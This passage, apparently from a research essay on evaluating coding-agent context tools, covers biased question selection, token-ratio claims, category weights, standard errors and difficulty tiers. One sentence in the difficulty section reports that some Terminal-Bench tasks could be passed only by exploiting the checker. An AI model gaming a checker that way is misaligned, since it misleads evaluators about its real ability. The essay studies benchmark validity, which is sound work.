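The paper's discussion of threats to validity covers the single model, the grading thresholds, the use of one repository per language and the graph's restriction to static structure, but not the choice of questions. This omission does little harm to the quality score, since a tool that loses on questions matched to its functions is unlikely to win on questions that suit it less. It matters more for the other main result, that the graph agent used about 1,000 tokens per question and the file-reading agent about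 10,000.

### How the questions shape efficiency claims

A quality score cannot exceed 1, but a ratio of token counts has no upper limit. It grows with the amount of reading that a question forces on the agent without the tool. The same project's website, DeusData's *codebase-memory-mcp*, advertises a much larger saving than the paper, based on five types of structural question:

| Question type | Tokens with graph | Tokens without graph | Ratio |
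|---|---|---|---|
| Find functions by pattern | 200 | 45,000 | 225 |
| Trace a chain of calls | 800 | 120,000 | 150 |
| Find unused code | 500 | 85,000 | 170 |
| List all web routes | 400 | 62,000 | 155 |
| Describe the architecture | 1,500 | 100,000 | 67 |
| All five | 3,400 | 412,000 | 121 |

The headline ratio could be anywhere from 67 to 225, depending on which of these five an evaluator picked. The tool looks twelve times as efficient here as in the paper, with a ratio of 121 instead of 10, mainly because answers without the graph used eight times as many tokens. They averaged about 82,000 tokens here and 10,000 in the paper. Answers with the graph used similar amounts in both, averaging about 680 tokens here and 1,000 in the paper.

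Some of that difference probably comes from the questions. To list every route or find all unused code, an agent without a graph may have to search the entire repository, but how it searches also matters. pantheon-org's reproduction notes on the tool, *codebase-memory-mcp* (2026), trace the advertised 99.2% reduction (the same reduction as a percentage) to a session that the tool's author ran on one undisclosed repository. That session compared the tool with a file-by-file text search, and there is no script for repeating the comparison. pantheon-org confirmed that the tool's replies are short but expects smaller reductions compared with an agent that reads files selectively.

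The benchmark for CodeGraph, a similar tool, has just one architecture question for each of seven repositories. Its makers report 35% lower cost, 59% fewer tokens and 70% fewer tool calls. An outside test, *I Tested CodeGraph on Hono* (2026), asked an agent five questions about a web framework that was not in the makers' benchmark. CodeGraph again reduced the number of tool calls, but it did not lower the cost.

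The same split appears when agents do whole coding tasks instead of answering questions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, gave CodeGraph to four combinations of agent and model on two benchmarks derived from issues. It did not reduce cost by more than random variation could explain in any of the eight comparisons, and it raised cost by 8% to 28% in four of them. With Claude Code, tool calls fell by more than a quarter, but each CodeGraph query returned 8 to 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary retrieval. The main model also did exploration that Claude Code had previously delegated to a cheaper model. Other agents often ran CodeGraph queries in addition to their usual searches. The models and settings also differ from those behind the makers' figures, so these results don't contradict them. Still, a compact overview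 saves the most reading when an agent has to survey a repository broadly, which architecture questions require and few bug fixes do.

An efficiency claim should come with the token count for each question under both conditions, so that readers can see whether most of the saving comes from one or two questions whose searches used a very large number of tokens.

### Question writers who already know the answer

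Researchers working on answering questions from Wikipedia encountered a related problem before coding agents existed. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared two ways of finding the passage that contains an answer. Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question, while the paper's own system learned from examples to match questions with relevant passages even when the words differ. Both used the same kind of language model to extract an answer from the passages, and both were scored by the percentage of questions on which that answer matched an accepted one.

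| Question set | Did the writers know the answer? | Keyword search | Learned search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

The first three sets come from what people typed into search engines, such as "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, which tend to include hints. One asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and adds that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. SQuAD's question writers had the Wikipedia paragraph and the answer in front of them, so their questions repeat many of the paragraph's words, which makes it easy to find by keyword.

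The five sets also differ in other ways, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole pattern. Lee and colleagues point out that SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions come from only 536 articles, which makes it unsuitable for training a learned search. The 13-point gap is therefore partly a result of how SQuAD was built. But the learned search does better on all three sets of genuine queries and on neither of the other two. A researcher with only SQuAD or TriviaQA would have chosen the wrong system for people who are looking for an answer.

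Even an evaluator who ignores the context tool can bias a coding suite by borrowing words from the source code. Someone with the source file open might write "What maximum does `RetryPolicy` set for failed payments?", while a developer new to the project would ask "How many times do we retry a failed payment?" An agent can answer the first question with one text search for `RetryPolicy`, so the tool adds little and its measured effect shrinks. If the evaluator borrows words from the tool's output instead, the question will tend to favour the tool.

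### Fair tasks in an experiment with programmers

Researchers who build tools for human programmers have had to design fair tasks for much longer than those who test coding agents. In *Software Systems as Cities*, Wettel, Lanza and Robbes (2011) tested CodeCity, which draws a program as a three-dimensional city with classes as buildings and packages as districts. Of the 41 participants from universities and industry, 22 used CodeCity and 19 used Excel and Eclipse, a standard programming environment.

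Before designing the experiment, the researchers surveyed more than 50 articles and compiled twelve rules. One is to use tasks close in scope and complexity to practitioners' real work. Another is to include some tasks that may not favour the tool, in order to discover its shortcomings. Two others are to give both groups the same data and to report every task separately. To follow the rule on data, they gave the Excel users tables of the measurements that CodeCity displays. They left out tasks on how software changes over time because Eclipse offered no fair equivalent, although they consider such tasks one of CodeCity's strengths.

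The researchers evaluating CodeCity first tried to take tasks from existing lists, including a well-known set of questions that developers ask, but none fitted. One list favoured tools that show running programs. The developers' questions covered only people reading source code, while CodeCity is also for architects and project managers. The researchers therefore wrote ten tasks of their own and published an explanation of who would need each answer and why.

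On eight of the tasks, each scored out of one point, CodeCity users scored 24% higher and finished 12% sooner, but the advantage depended on the task. CodeCity helped a great deal with estimating how far a change would spread. On the larger program, its users scored 0.54 on this task and the others scored 0.04. For precise lookups, such as finding the three classes with the most methods, it was about as good as a spreadsheet.

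Those totals omit a ninth scored task, which asked for the three classes with the most lines of code per method. CodeCity users averaged 0.06 on it and the others 0.86. The researchers then excluded it, explaining that it required customisation features and a programming language that they had not taught the participants. If the task is restored with the same one-point weight, CodeCity users score 6.03 out of nine and the others 5.66. The accuracy gain then falls from 24% to about 6%, and the time saving from 12% to about 3%.

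The exclusion is defensible, because the task tested training more than the idea of showing code as a city. However, the researchers decided this after seeing the scores, and they kept the change-impact task, on which the other group scored almost nothing. A new user of CodeCity would also lack the training. Wettel and colleagues published the figures for the excluded task, so anyone can do this recalculation.

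### A procedure for writing the questions

The first step is to have people who have not seen the tool write the questions, since they cannot copy its functions or vocabulary. Their instructions should name the repositories and the ability being tested, for instance "finding the code that a change affects", but leave out the tool's documentation and sample output. Maintainers of the repositories are good candidates, although they already know many of the answers and may give away file or function names in their questions.

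Outside writers cost more and may produce questions that have nothing to do with the tool's purpose. Writing the questions with them is cheaper but protects less against bias towards the tool. For example, in *LogicLens*, Usai, Montagnini and colleagues (2026) wrote thirty questions with experts in the field to test a tool that answers questions across several repositories. Their example questions, such as how a process works or what causes an error, closely resemble the ones they use to explain what the tool is for. The experts may well have wanted to know these things, but nobody can tell whether they would have asked the same questions without the toolmakers present.

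Where possible, the writers should start from questions that developers have asked in chat logs, issue discussions or recorded sessions, and keep the original wording. This avoids the hints that come from knowing the answer. Somebody still has to find the answers, though, and Lee and colleagues note that annotators of genuine search queries need automatic help, which can bias the answers towards whatever that help returns. Annotators of a coding suite should therefore use something other than the tool under test. Real questions can also be too vague to grade, or may not cover a new kind of tool, as Wettel and colleagues found. In that case the writers can do as they did and record, for every question, who would ask it and what that person would do with the answer. A question such as "Which node types does the graph contain?" would be hard to justify this way.

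The suite also needs control questions, which the tool should not help with. In *I Tested CodeGraph on Hono*, the control was a plain text search. The agent used CodeGraph in all four runs of each of the other questions and in none of the control runs, as it should. If an agent does worse on control questions with the tool, the tool is distracting it. If it does better, something other than the tool's information must be helping, perhaps extra instructions in the prompt.

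Control questions dilute a tool's measured benefit, and toolmakers may object to this. If the tool adds 20 points on twenty questions and nothing on ten controls, the average gain over all thirty is 13.3 points. Reporting the controls separately solves this problem. The controls also need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

Evaluators should log whether the agent used the tool on each question, because the score doesn't show this. The Hono test discarded runs in which the tool failed to connect. In Orbit's *Graph Token-Usage Benchmark* (2026), a toolmaker's test with tasks such as locating code and tracing calls, agents that were free to choose almost never used the graph functions. Without the log, a reader might take the lack of a difference as evidence that the graph's information was useless.

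Writers will reject some questions, and they should keep a list of them with the reasons. They can reject a question because it is ambiguous or has no definite answer, but not because the tool did poorly on it. The list takes little work, and without it readers can be left unable to tell what happened to the missing questions. LogicLens, for example, gives its results as percentages of thirty questions, but 69.5%, 26.0% and 52.2% are not possible shares of thirty. They correspond to 16, 6 and 12 answers out of 23, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other seven. If all seven exist and were inaccurate, the share of highly accurate answers would be 53% instead of 69.5%, and if all seven were highly accurate, it would be 77%.

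The evaluators should freeze the question set before any run that counts, for example by publishing a dated copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that they cannot drop questions once they know the scores. They should freeze the tool as well, because a maker who can see the questions can still adjust the tool to suit them.

The main argument against fixing the question set early is that some faults appear only when an agent tries to answer. A pilot catches most of these. Wettel and colleagues improved their materials over four pilot sessions with nine participants in total and left those results out of the analysis. A pilot for a coding suite should use separate repositories or questions that the evaluators will not reuse. It is risky to pilot the real questions on the agent without the tool and keep only those it gets wrong. Some of those failures will be bad luck, so the agent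 would do better on a second attempt even without the tool. If the evaluators use the pilot results as the baseline, they will count that improvement as part of the tool's effect. Running the agent again without the tool removes this error, but the suite will still contain only questions that leave the tool plenty of room to help.

If evaluators find a serious fault in a question after the main runs, they can still correct or remove the question, provided they report the result with and without the change.

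## Choosing question categories and their weights

A suite of fairly worded questions can still mislead if it has too many of one kind. Its writers have to decide which kinds of question to include (coverage) and how much each kind counts towards the total (weighting). Evidence about which questions exist is much easier to find than evidence about how often they come up.

### Evaluators' judgement

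The quickest way to choose question categories is to think them up. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai did this, and all five of their categories lie within what their map describes. People with no tool to promote can cover a wider range. For *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), professional software engineers wrote 124 questions about open-source repositories, alongside separate test-writing and refactoring tasks. The questions cover architecture and system design, the root causes of faults, onboarding (what a newcomer to the code would ask), security, and the use of libraries and programming interfaces. Many require the agent to run the software and report what it does. One question, which a stored graph of the code cannot answer, is how the monitoring program Grafana prioritizes work when alert checks fall behind and a data source stops responding.

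Raghavendra and colleagues chose kinds of work that existing benchmarks neglect. This is a good reason to include a category, but it doesn't show how large the category should be.

### Studies of programmers at work

Researchers can instead study what programmers need to know while they work. Sillito (2006), in *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, did this in two qualitative studies, which Sillito, Murphy and De Volder (2008), in *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task*, later presented in a journal. In one study, newcomers made assigned changes to a medium-sized program. In the other, industrial programmers made changes of their own to code they already knew. The analysis produced 44 types of question in four categories, which differ in the kind and amount of information an answer needs:

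- finding a starting point, such as the code behind an error message
- building on that point, for instance by asking what calls a function
- understanding how several connected pieces of code work together
- relating such groups of code to each other or to a planned change, for instance by asking what the change will affect

An evaluator can use this list to check a suite's coverage. A suite with questions only about single functions and their immediate neighbours leaves out the last two categories.

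But the list is a poor source of weights. If a suite has one question for each of the 44 types, a category's weight depends on how finely the researchers divided it, not on how often programmers ask such questions. The types also depend on the programmers' tools. *Live Programming and Software Evolution* (2019) partially repeated the study in an environment that shows the effects of code as the programmer edits it. Its 17 sessions yielded 1,161 questions and eight new question types, and the environment affected how developers asked questions.

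A developer who delegates a change to a coding agent may never ask where a function is called, because the agent has to find out for itself. Sillito's categories are therefore better suited to supporting a claim that a tool helps agents navigate code than a claim about what developers ask agents to do.

### Questions mined from public discussions

Public issue trackers contain far more questions than any observer could collect in person. For *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) downloaded 77,100 issues from twelve popular Python projects and kept the 41,955 with at least 1,000 characters. A language model extracted 127,415 questions about understanding code from these issues. Two annotators sorted a random sample of 1,000 questions by hand and derived four groups named after question words, each covering three purposes. "Where" questions, for example, are for finding a feature, an identifier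 or the path that data takes. GPT-5 then classified the remaining questions. "How" questions made up 35.2%, "where" 28.4%, "why" 23.1% and "what" 13.3%.

Peng and colleagues turned recurring patterns in these 127,415 questions into templates, such as one for asking which subclasses inherit from a given class, and included none of the original questions in the benchmark. A program parsed each repository into a graph, and a language model filled in the templates using a small part of the graph centred on one class or function. Experts then screened and corrected the questions and answers, keeping 48 questions for each of 15 repositories, with the same number for each question word. The categories come from real discussions, but the wording and the choice of code elements do not. Anyone testing a tool that stores a similar graph should be wary of such questions, because they are generated from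 the kind of structure the tool contains.

The mined percentages are also limited to questions in long posts about well-known Python libraries. The length filter removes short queries, and developers have no need to open an issue about something they can find with a quick search. *CoReQA* (2025) draws on a wider range of issues and comments, from 176 repositories in four languages, but has the same bias towards questions that people could not answer alone.

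Evaluators can also let an algorithm form the categories. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) converted about 1.69 million issues from 3,468 repositories into numerical representations of their meaning and grouped similar ones into 50 clusters. A language model named the clusters, and people merged or clarified overlapping ones, leaving 48 topics. This method makes it harder to overlook unfashionable topics such as packaging or command-line arguments. The evaluators still chose the number of clusters, though, and the questions did not come directly from the issues. A coding agent read sample issues from each topic and wrote the questions, which human annotators then revised.

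In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to what people wrote. They took questions from GitHub Discussions, where users ask for help without necessarily reporting a fault, and used a language model to add the content of linked pages when a question depended on it. Their three categories are project architecture, business logic (what the software does and how data moves through it) and implementation details. These categories come from earlier research on how people understand programs.

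Even so, filtering changed the mix of questions that users produced. Yang and colleagues began with 5,233 answered discussions. Removing those that relied on images or had little to do with understanding code left 2,613, and automated checks reduced these to 1,107. Human reviewers then discarded more than half of these, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the repository, leaving 500. A context tool would probably add little on the discarded questions, so its average effect is likely to be larger on RepoProbe than on the original discussions.

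### Usage data

A company that runs a coding agent can see what its users request. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the categories, difficulty and mix of their tasks with Tencent's internal classifications of user requests. They started from real code changes or invented business scenarios and wrote short, informal requests in the voice of a developer, product manager or other colleague, without copying any user's request.

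The 80 coding tasks fall into 18 categories. Ten of the tasks are bug fixes, and only four test repository understanding by asking for a report. If Tencent's users are typical, a suite of only questions about code covers a small part of what people want from an agent.

But Cai and colleagues do not publish the usage shares, so nobody outside the company can check how closely the mix follows real use, although anyone can inspect and rerun the tasks. They also describe the small share of bug fixes, one in eight tasks, as a deliberate expansion beyond earlier benchmarks, so it is unclear whether that share reflects what their users do or an editorial choice. For the separate set of office tasks, they state that the scenario groups are not estimates of production traffic.

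The five suites differ in who chose the categories, who wrote the questions and how many questions each category has:

| Suite | Basis of the categories | Who wrote the final questions | Questions or tasks | Categories | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas (questions only) | Expert judgement | Professional engineers | 124 | 5 | 25 |
| RepoProbe | Earlier research on program understanding | GitHub users, with additions by a model | 500 | 3 | 167 |
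| SWE-QA | Mined questions, sorted by hand | A model filling in templates, then experts | 720 | 12 | 60 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Mined issues, grouped by an algorithm | A coding agent, then human annotators | 260 | 48 | 5 |
| WorkBuddy Bench (coding only) | Internal usage data | The benchmark's makers | 80 | 18 | 4 |

Combining sources is the most practical approach for a small suite. Evaluators can use Sillito's list and the mined taxonomies to find which kinds of question are missing, and can base the weights on usage data if they can get it.

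### Equal numbers are also a weighting

Many authors put the same number of questions in every category because it seems neutral. Averaging over all questions then treats every category as equally important. In SWE-QA, equal numbers raise the share of "what" questions from 13.3% to 25% and lower that of "how" questions from 35.2% to 25%. SWE-QA-Pro has between four and nine questions on each topic, so a rare topic counts about as much as a common one. Lyu and colleagues intended this because they wanted to cover neglected topics.

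Equal numbers of questions can still be a good design, because they let evaluators measure each category about equally well and apply other weights when calculating the total. Peng and colleagues published scores for each question word, so anyone can do this for the six models they tested with the agent framework OpenHands. Using the shares from the mined issues instead of equal quarters raises each model's score by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 100 and doesn't change the models' order. The weights hardly matter because the average scores for the four question words are all between 65.8 and 69.8.

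Weights may still matter for questions about understanding code, because question words may be a poor way to divide those questions. Within the "what" group, average scores range from 61.8 for exploring architecture to 68.9 for explaining a concept, a wider gap than the one between the four groups. RepoProbe's scores also vary little between its categories. They average 53.8% for architecture, 52.3% for business logic and 51.2% for implementation details, so no weighting of these three could move the overall average by more than 2.6 points. The averages vary more across programming languages, from 38.4% for QML to 57.6% for TypeScript, although some languages have few questions and part of that spread may be noise.

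Categories are most useful for weighting when the tool's expected effect is similar within each category but differs between categories. For a tool that stores which functions call which, "can be answered from the call graph", "needs the call graph and the code" and "needs only the code" would be more informative categories than "what", "why", "where" and "how". Evaluators should also keep labels that users can recognise in their own work, because users otherwise can't estimate what share of their questions falls into each category. A question can have both kinds of label.

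Scores in WorkBuddy Bench differ widely between categories. Agents averaged 0.47 out of 1 on bug fixes and 0.94 on building new data pipelines from a clear specification. A team that mostly fixes bugs would learn little from the average over all 80 tasks.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Two invented tools show what this can do to a comparison. Tool A stores dependencies between components, and tool B stores short summaries of what each function does. The effects are in percentage points:

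| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on dependency questions | +20 | +5 |
| Effect on behaviour questions | 0 | +10 |
| Total with 70% dependency, 30% behaviour | 14 | 6.5 |
| Total with 50% of each | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total with 20% dependency, 80% behaviour | 4 | 9 |

In a suite with 70% dependency questions, A looks more than twice as good as B. The same measurements make B more than twice as good as A for a team whose work is 80% about behaviour. Splitting the questions evenly between dependency and behaviour would still mislead this team, because A would also score higher on that suite.

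The team may not know its exact shares, but it can work out where the ranking changes. If x is the share of dependency questions, A's total is 20x and B's is 5x + 10(1 − x). These are equal when x = 0.4, so the team only has to judge whether dependency questions make up more or less than 40% of its work.

A published comparison of two agents has the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, each running in its maker's own agent, solved almost the same share of the SWE Atlas question tasks (40.8% and 40.3%). But Opus did much better on security questions, and GPT-5.4 did better on onboarding questions. In the rest of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored higher on writing tests (44.4% to 38.5%) and Opus scored higher on refactoring (48.6% to 44.3%). If differences of this size are not due to chance, a team that mostly refactors could reasonably choose a different model from one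 that mostly writes tests.

### What to report

A report on a context tool should give, for each category, the number of questions, the scores with and without the tool, and the tool effect with its uncertainty. It should also give the weights used to compute the total and where they came from. If the weights are guesses, the report should label them as guesses and show the total under two or three plausible alternatives. If it compares two tools, it should also give the category share at which their ranking changes.

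The report should also keep the unweighted total, because most readers will compare that figure with other results. Evaluators should choose the main weights before they see the scores. Otherwise they could try several defensible sets of weights and publish the most flattering result.

Some real work will fall outside every category. Suppose the suite's categories cover 60% of a team's requests, and a tool's weighted average effect on those is 10 points. If the tool does nothing for the other 40%, its average effect across all the team's requests is 6 points. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 10 points, but using that figure for all requests assumes that the tool helps just as much with the untested work. It is safer to report the 10 points together with the 60% coverage.

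### Why small categories give noisy effects

Effects per category are useful only if the categories contain enough questions. Suppose a category has ten, and the agent answers five correctly without the tool and seven with it, a tool effect of 20 points. Three answers changed from wrong to right, one changed from right to wrong, and six stayed the same. The standard error, which indicates how far the measured effect is likely to be from the effect over a very large number of similar questions, is

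√((v − D²) / (n − 1))

where v is the share of questions whose result changed, D is the tool effect as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Here it is √((0.4 − 0.04) / 9) = 0.20, or 20 points, which is as large as the effect itself. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors in each direction, from −20 to +60 points.

This approximation is crude for ten questions, but a simple count leads to the same conclusion. If the tool made no difference and each of the four changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen 62.5% of the time.

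With the same proportions, the standard error is 9.6 points for 40 questions and 6.0 points for 100. Running the same ten questions several times removes some of the luck in individual runs, but the result still depends on those ten questions.

Reweighting can increase the noise. If the errors in different categories are independent, the standard error of a weighted total is √(Σ w_c²·SE_c²), where w_c is the weight of category c and SE_c is its standard error. If a suite has 40 dependency questions and 10 behaviour questions, and answers change in the same proportions as above, the plain average has a standard error of about 8.7 points. Giving behaviour a weight of 80%, to match a team's work, raises the standard error to 16 points, because the total then depends mostly on the ten behaviour questions. With 40 behaviour questions and 10 dependency questions, the standard error of the reweighted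 total would be 8.7 points again. Evaluators who know roughly which weights they will use should therefore write more questions for the categories with the largest weights.

If evaluators tested a tool that had no effect separately on 48 topics at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect two or three apparently significant results by chance. With about five questions per topic, even a large real effect would be hard to detect. Fine categories are useful for checking coverage, but a suite of this size should report effects for a few broader groups. Evaluators should choose those groups before the runs, so that they cannot keep merging topics until a pattern they like appears.

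### Questions about the same repository

The standard error formula assumes that each question provides independent evidence, but questions about the same repository often do not. If a tool fails to parse the repository's build files, it may give bad information for every question that depends on them. If the project has excellent documentation, the agent may not need the tool for any of the questions.

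Survey researchers have a standard correction for this. With m questions per repository and a correlation ρ between the effects on questions from the same repository, n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. *AgentRadio* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, reports that the 124 SWE Atlas questions come from eleven codebases. If ρ were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, they would be equivalent to about 61 independent questions. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai's 240 questions about eight repositories would also be equivalent to about 61, and adding more questions about the same repositories could never raise that total above 80. Adding repositories is then more useful than adding questions. The correction matters for claims about repositories in general, but much less for a team that only wants to know how the tool performs on the repositories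 in the suite.

A simple solution is to calculate the difference for each repository and treat the repositories as the sample. In the SWE-QA results, GPT-5.1 scored 0.64 points higher than GLM-4.6 on average over the 15 repositories. It did better in ten and worse in five, with differences from −1.4 points on django to +3.6 on matplotlib. The mean difference has a standard error of 0.37, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +1.4 points, so GPT-5.1's lead could be due to the choice of repositories. An evaluator can calculate an interval for a tool's effect in the same way. Each category should also include questions from several repositories, as each question word does in SWE-QA. If all the dependency questions concern one project, an evaluator can't tell whether the tool is good at dependencies or suits that project.

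Repeated runs of the same question are even more closely related. Raghavendra and colleagues ran every task three times and calculated their confidence intervals as if each run were a separate task. For GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent, this gives a score of 43.5% plus or minus 3.3 points over the whole benchmark. The model solved 29.2% of the tasks in all three runs. If the runs were independent and all tasks equally hard, that figure would be about 8%. Treating the 284 tasks as the sample widens the margin to between 4.5 and 5.2 points, depending on how many of the other tasks the model solved once and how many twice. This wider margin still doesn't account for tasks that share a repository.

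## Setting difficulty tiers

Difficulty tiers are categories too, so the mix of easy and hard questions affects the total score in the same way as the mix of subjects. Evaluators who assign tiers also claim that the questions in one tier are harder than those in another, and whether that is true depends on what they mean by "hard".

| Basis of the label | What "hard" means | What the label depends on |
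|---|---|---|
| Author's judgement | The answer takes many steps of reasoning | The author, and the route to the answer that the author has in mind |
| Human time | An expert would need a long time | Who the expert is and how well they know the code |
| Pass rate | Existing models usually fail | Which models took the test, and whether the question is sound |
| Measurable property | The task has a high count of something, such as functions to edit | Whether that property is what makes agents fail |

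### The author's judgement

The easiest method is for authors to label each question as they write it, by how much reasoning they think it needs. The label may be wrong if the agent solves the question differently than the author expected. For example, finding the one file among 2,000 that defines `parse_date` sounds laborious, but an agent can do it with a single text search.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested difficulty labels on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had marked easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of twelve models. Three scores can fall in six orders, so meaningless labels would have produced this order for about two of the twelve.

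Difficulty labels from a language model may be even less useful. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured the rank correlation between difficulty labels and pass rates on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. A correlation of −1 means that harder labels always go with lower pass rates, and 0 means no relationship. For labels that a model set while generating the tasks, the correlation was between −0.07 and −0.11. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, where people write and rate the tasks, it was −0.46.

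### The time a person would need

Human time is easier to interpret than "hard", and the best-known example comes from SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three of them reviewed each task, and the annotators also estimated how long a fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. OpenAI kept 500 tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed the mix:

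| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed in the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not given |

More than nine in ten tasks were therefore small jobs. Brand and Denain attribute this to the requirement that each task come from a merged change that also altered the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, but researchers still use its labels to study difficulty.

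The estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that the sample is tiny and that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. An estimate that is accurate for someone familiar with a project could be far too low for a newcomer.

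Human completion time predicts difficulty for agents better on some sets of tasks than on others. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used 170 METR tasks that ranged from single-step computer operations to AI research, and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty for models. The fit was weaker on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, where times predicted from the models' results accounted for 45% of the variation in people's recorded times. A suite whose questions all take a developer between one and ten minutes covers a much narrower range than the METR tasks, so time would probably be a weaker predictor of which questions an agent will miss.

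Agents also struggle with some things that people find quick. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer as a person would. Of the tasks that take a skilled user more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Agents have difficulty seeing the screen and responding to it, which people do easily.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that none of them solved. Twelve of these tasks required changing at most ten lines in one file, and annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour. The best agent found the right file every time. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents lacked knowledge of the subject or of how the program's parts fit together. Some of the tasks may be faulty, though. Brand and Denain checked 40 tasks that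 five leading submissions had all failed and, using a deliberately strict standard, judged 14 invalid.

Task writers can also overestimate difficulty. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds. It accepts difficulty for a human expert as a starting point but recommends trial runs with several strong models, because these runs often show that a supposedly hard task is easy.

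### The pass rates of existing models

Evaluators can define a task's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it, instead of guessing. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) did this in *DARE* for SWE-bench Verified, using 125 agent configurations that had attempted all 500 tasks. They split the configurations into groups in several ways and compared the groups' difficulty rankings. The rank correlation was 0.81 between agents running OpenAI's models and those running Anthropic's, 0.89 between stronger and weaker agents, and 0.92 between earlier and later submissions.

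The order of tasks by difficulty is fairly stable, but failure rates fall as agents improve. A tier defined as "at least 60% of agents fail" may be nearly empty a year later, so evaluators who use such a threshold should name the agents and the date.

Pass rates are hard to compare when different agents have attempted different questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this by estimating an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each question, both on one scale, so that

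chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (β) succeeds half the time, and an agent whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply this statistical model to coding benchmarks and split θ into one part for the language model and one for the software that gives it tools. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that β also reflects anything else about a task that changes the results, such as an overly strict checker, an impossible requirement or a repository that was in the models' training data.

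These problems matter most for questions that no agent gets right, which would all go into the hardest tier. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly. Only 78 passed their checks. Of the rest, 14 had a reference solution that failed, 8 were affected mainly by infrastructure faults, 4 could be passed only by exploiting the checker, and 21 lacked enough evidence that anyone could solve them. Even the 78 are only candidates for genuine difficulty, because 53 of them had just one recorded run of the reference solution.

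Pass rates from a single agent are also a poor basis for difficulty tiers. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 tasks that one agent had attempted about five times each. The agent always solved 49.8% of the tasks and never solved 32.5%, so only 17.7% had a pass rate in between.

Running many agents is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict difficulty from a task's text. Krsteski and Meyer's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with measured difficulty when their method had access to other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it did not. Such predictions may help an author choose which draft questions to try first, but they are too inaccurate for assigning tiers.

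### A measurable property of the task

Difficulty tiers depend less on an author's opinion when they are based on something anyone can count, such as the number of files a task involves. The property must also make agents more likely to fail. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, counts the key operations an expert would perform and rates tasks with up to 6 as easy, 7 to 12 as medium and 13 or more as hard. All eleven models tested had lower success rates on each harder tier.

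The number of steps can be a misleading measure of difficulty if an agent can do many of them at once. Huang and colleagues therefore separate a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Looking up the licence of each of twenty packages is a lot of work but has little depth, because one script can do it. Following an error through five services may have more depth if the agent must read each log to know where to look next.

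Huang and colleagues estimated a task's depth by telling two models how many turns they had and recording the smallest limit at which either succeeded. Among 105 tasks from two human-curated benchmarks, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after adjusting for the amount of work (a correlation of −0.31). Once depth was known, the number of turns a model took without a limit did not help predict pass rates. Depth measured this way depends on the two models as well as the task.

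### CABRA, where a parameter sets the size

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, go further and generate tasks whose size they control exactly. Their framework, CABRA, published in October 2026, builds small programs from scratch as a network of functions that call one another. It then asks for one of five changes, such as removing functions that nothing calls or passing a new parameter down through the network. A number n sets the size of one aspect at a time:

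- how many functions the agent has to edit
- how many other functions it has to search through
- how many steps of computation decide whether a piece of code will run
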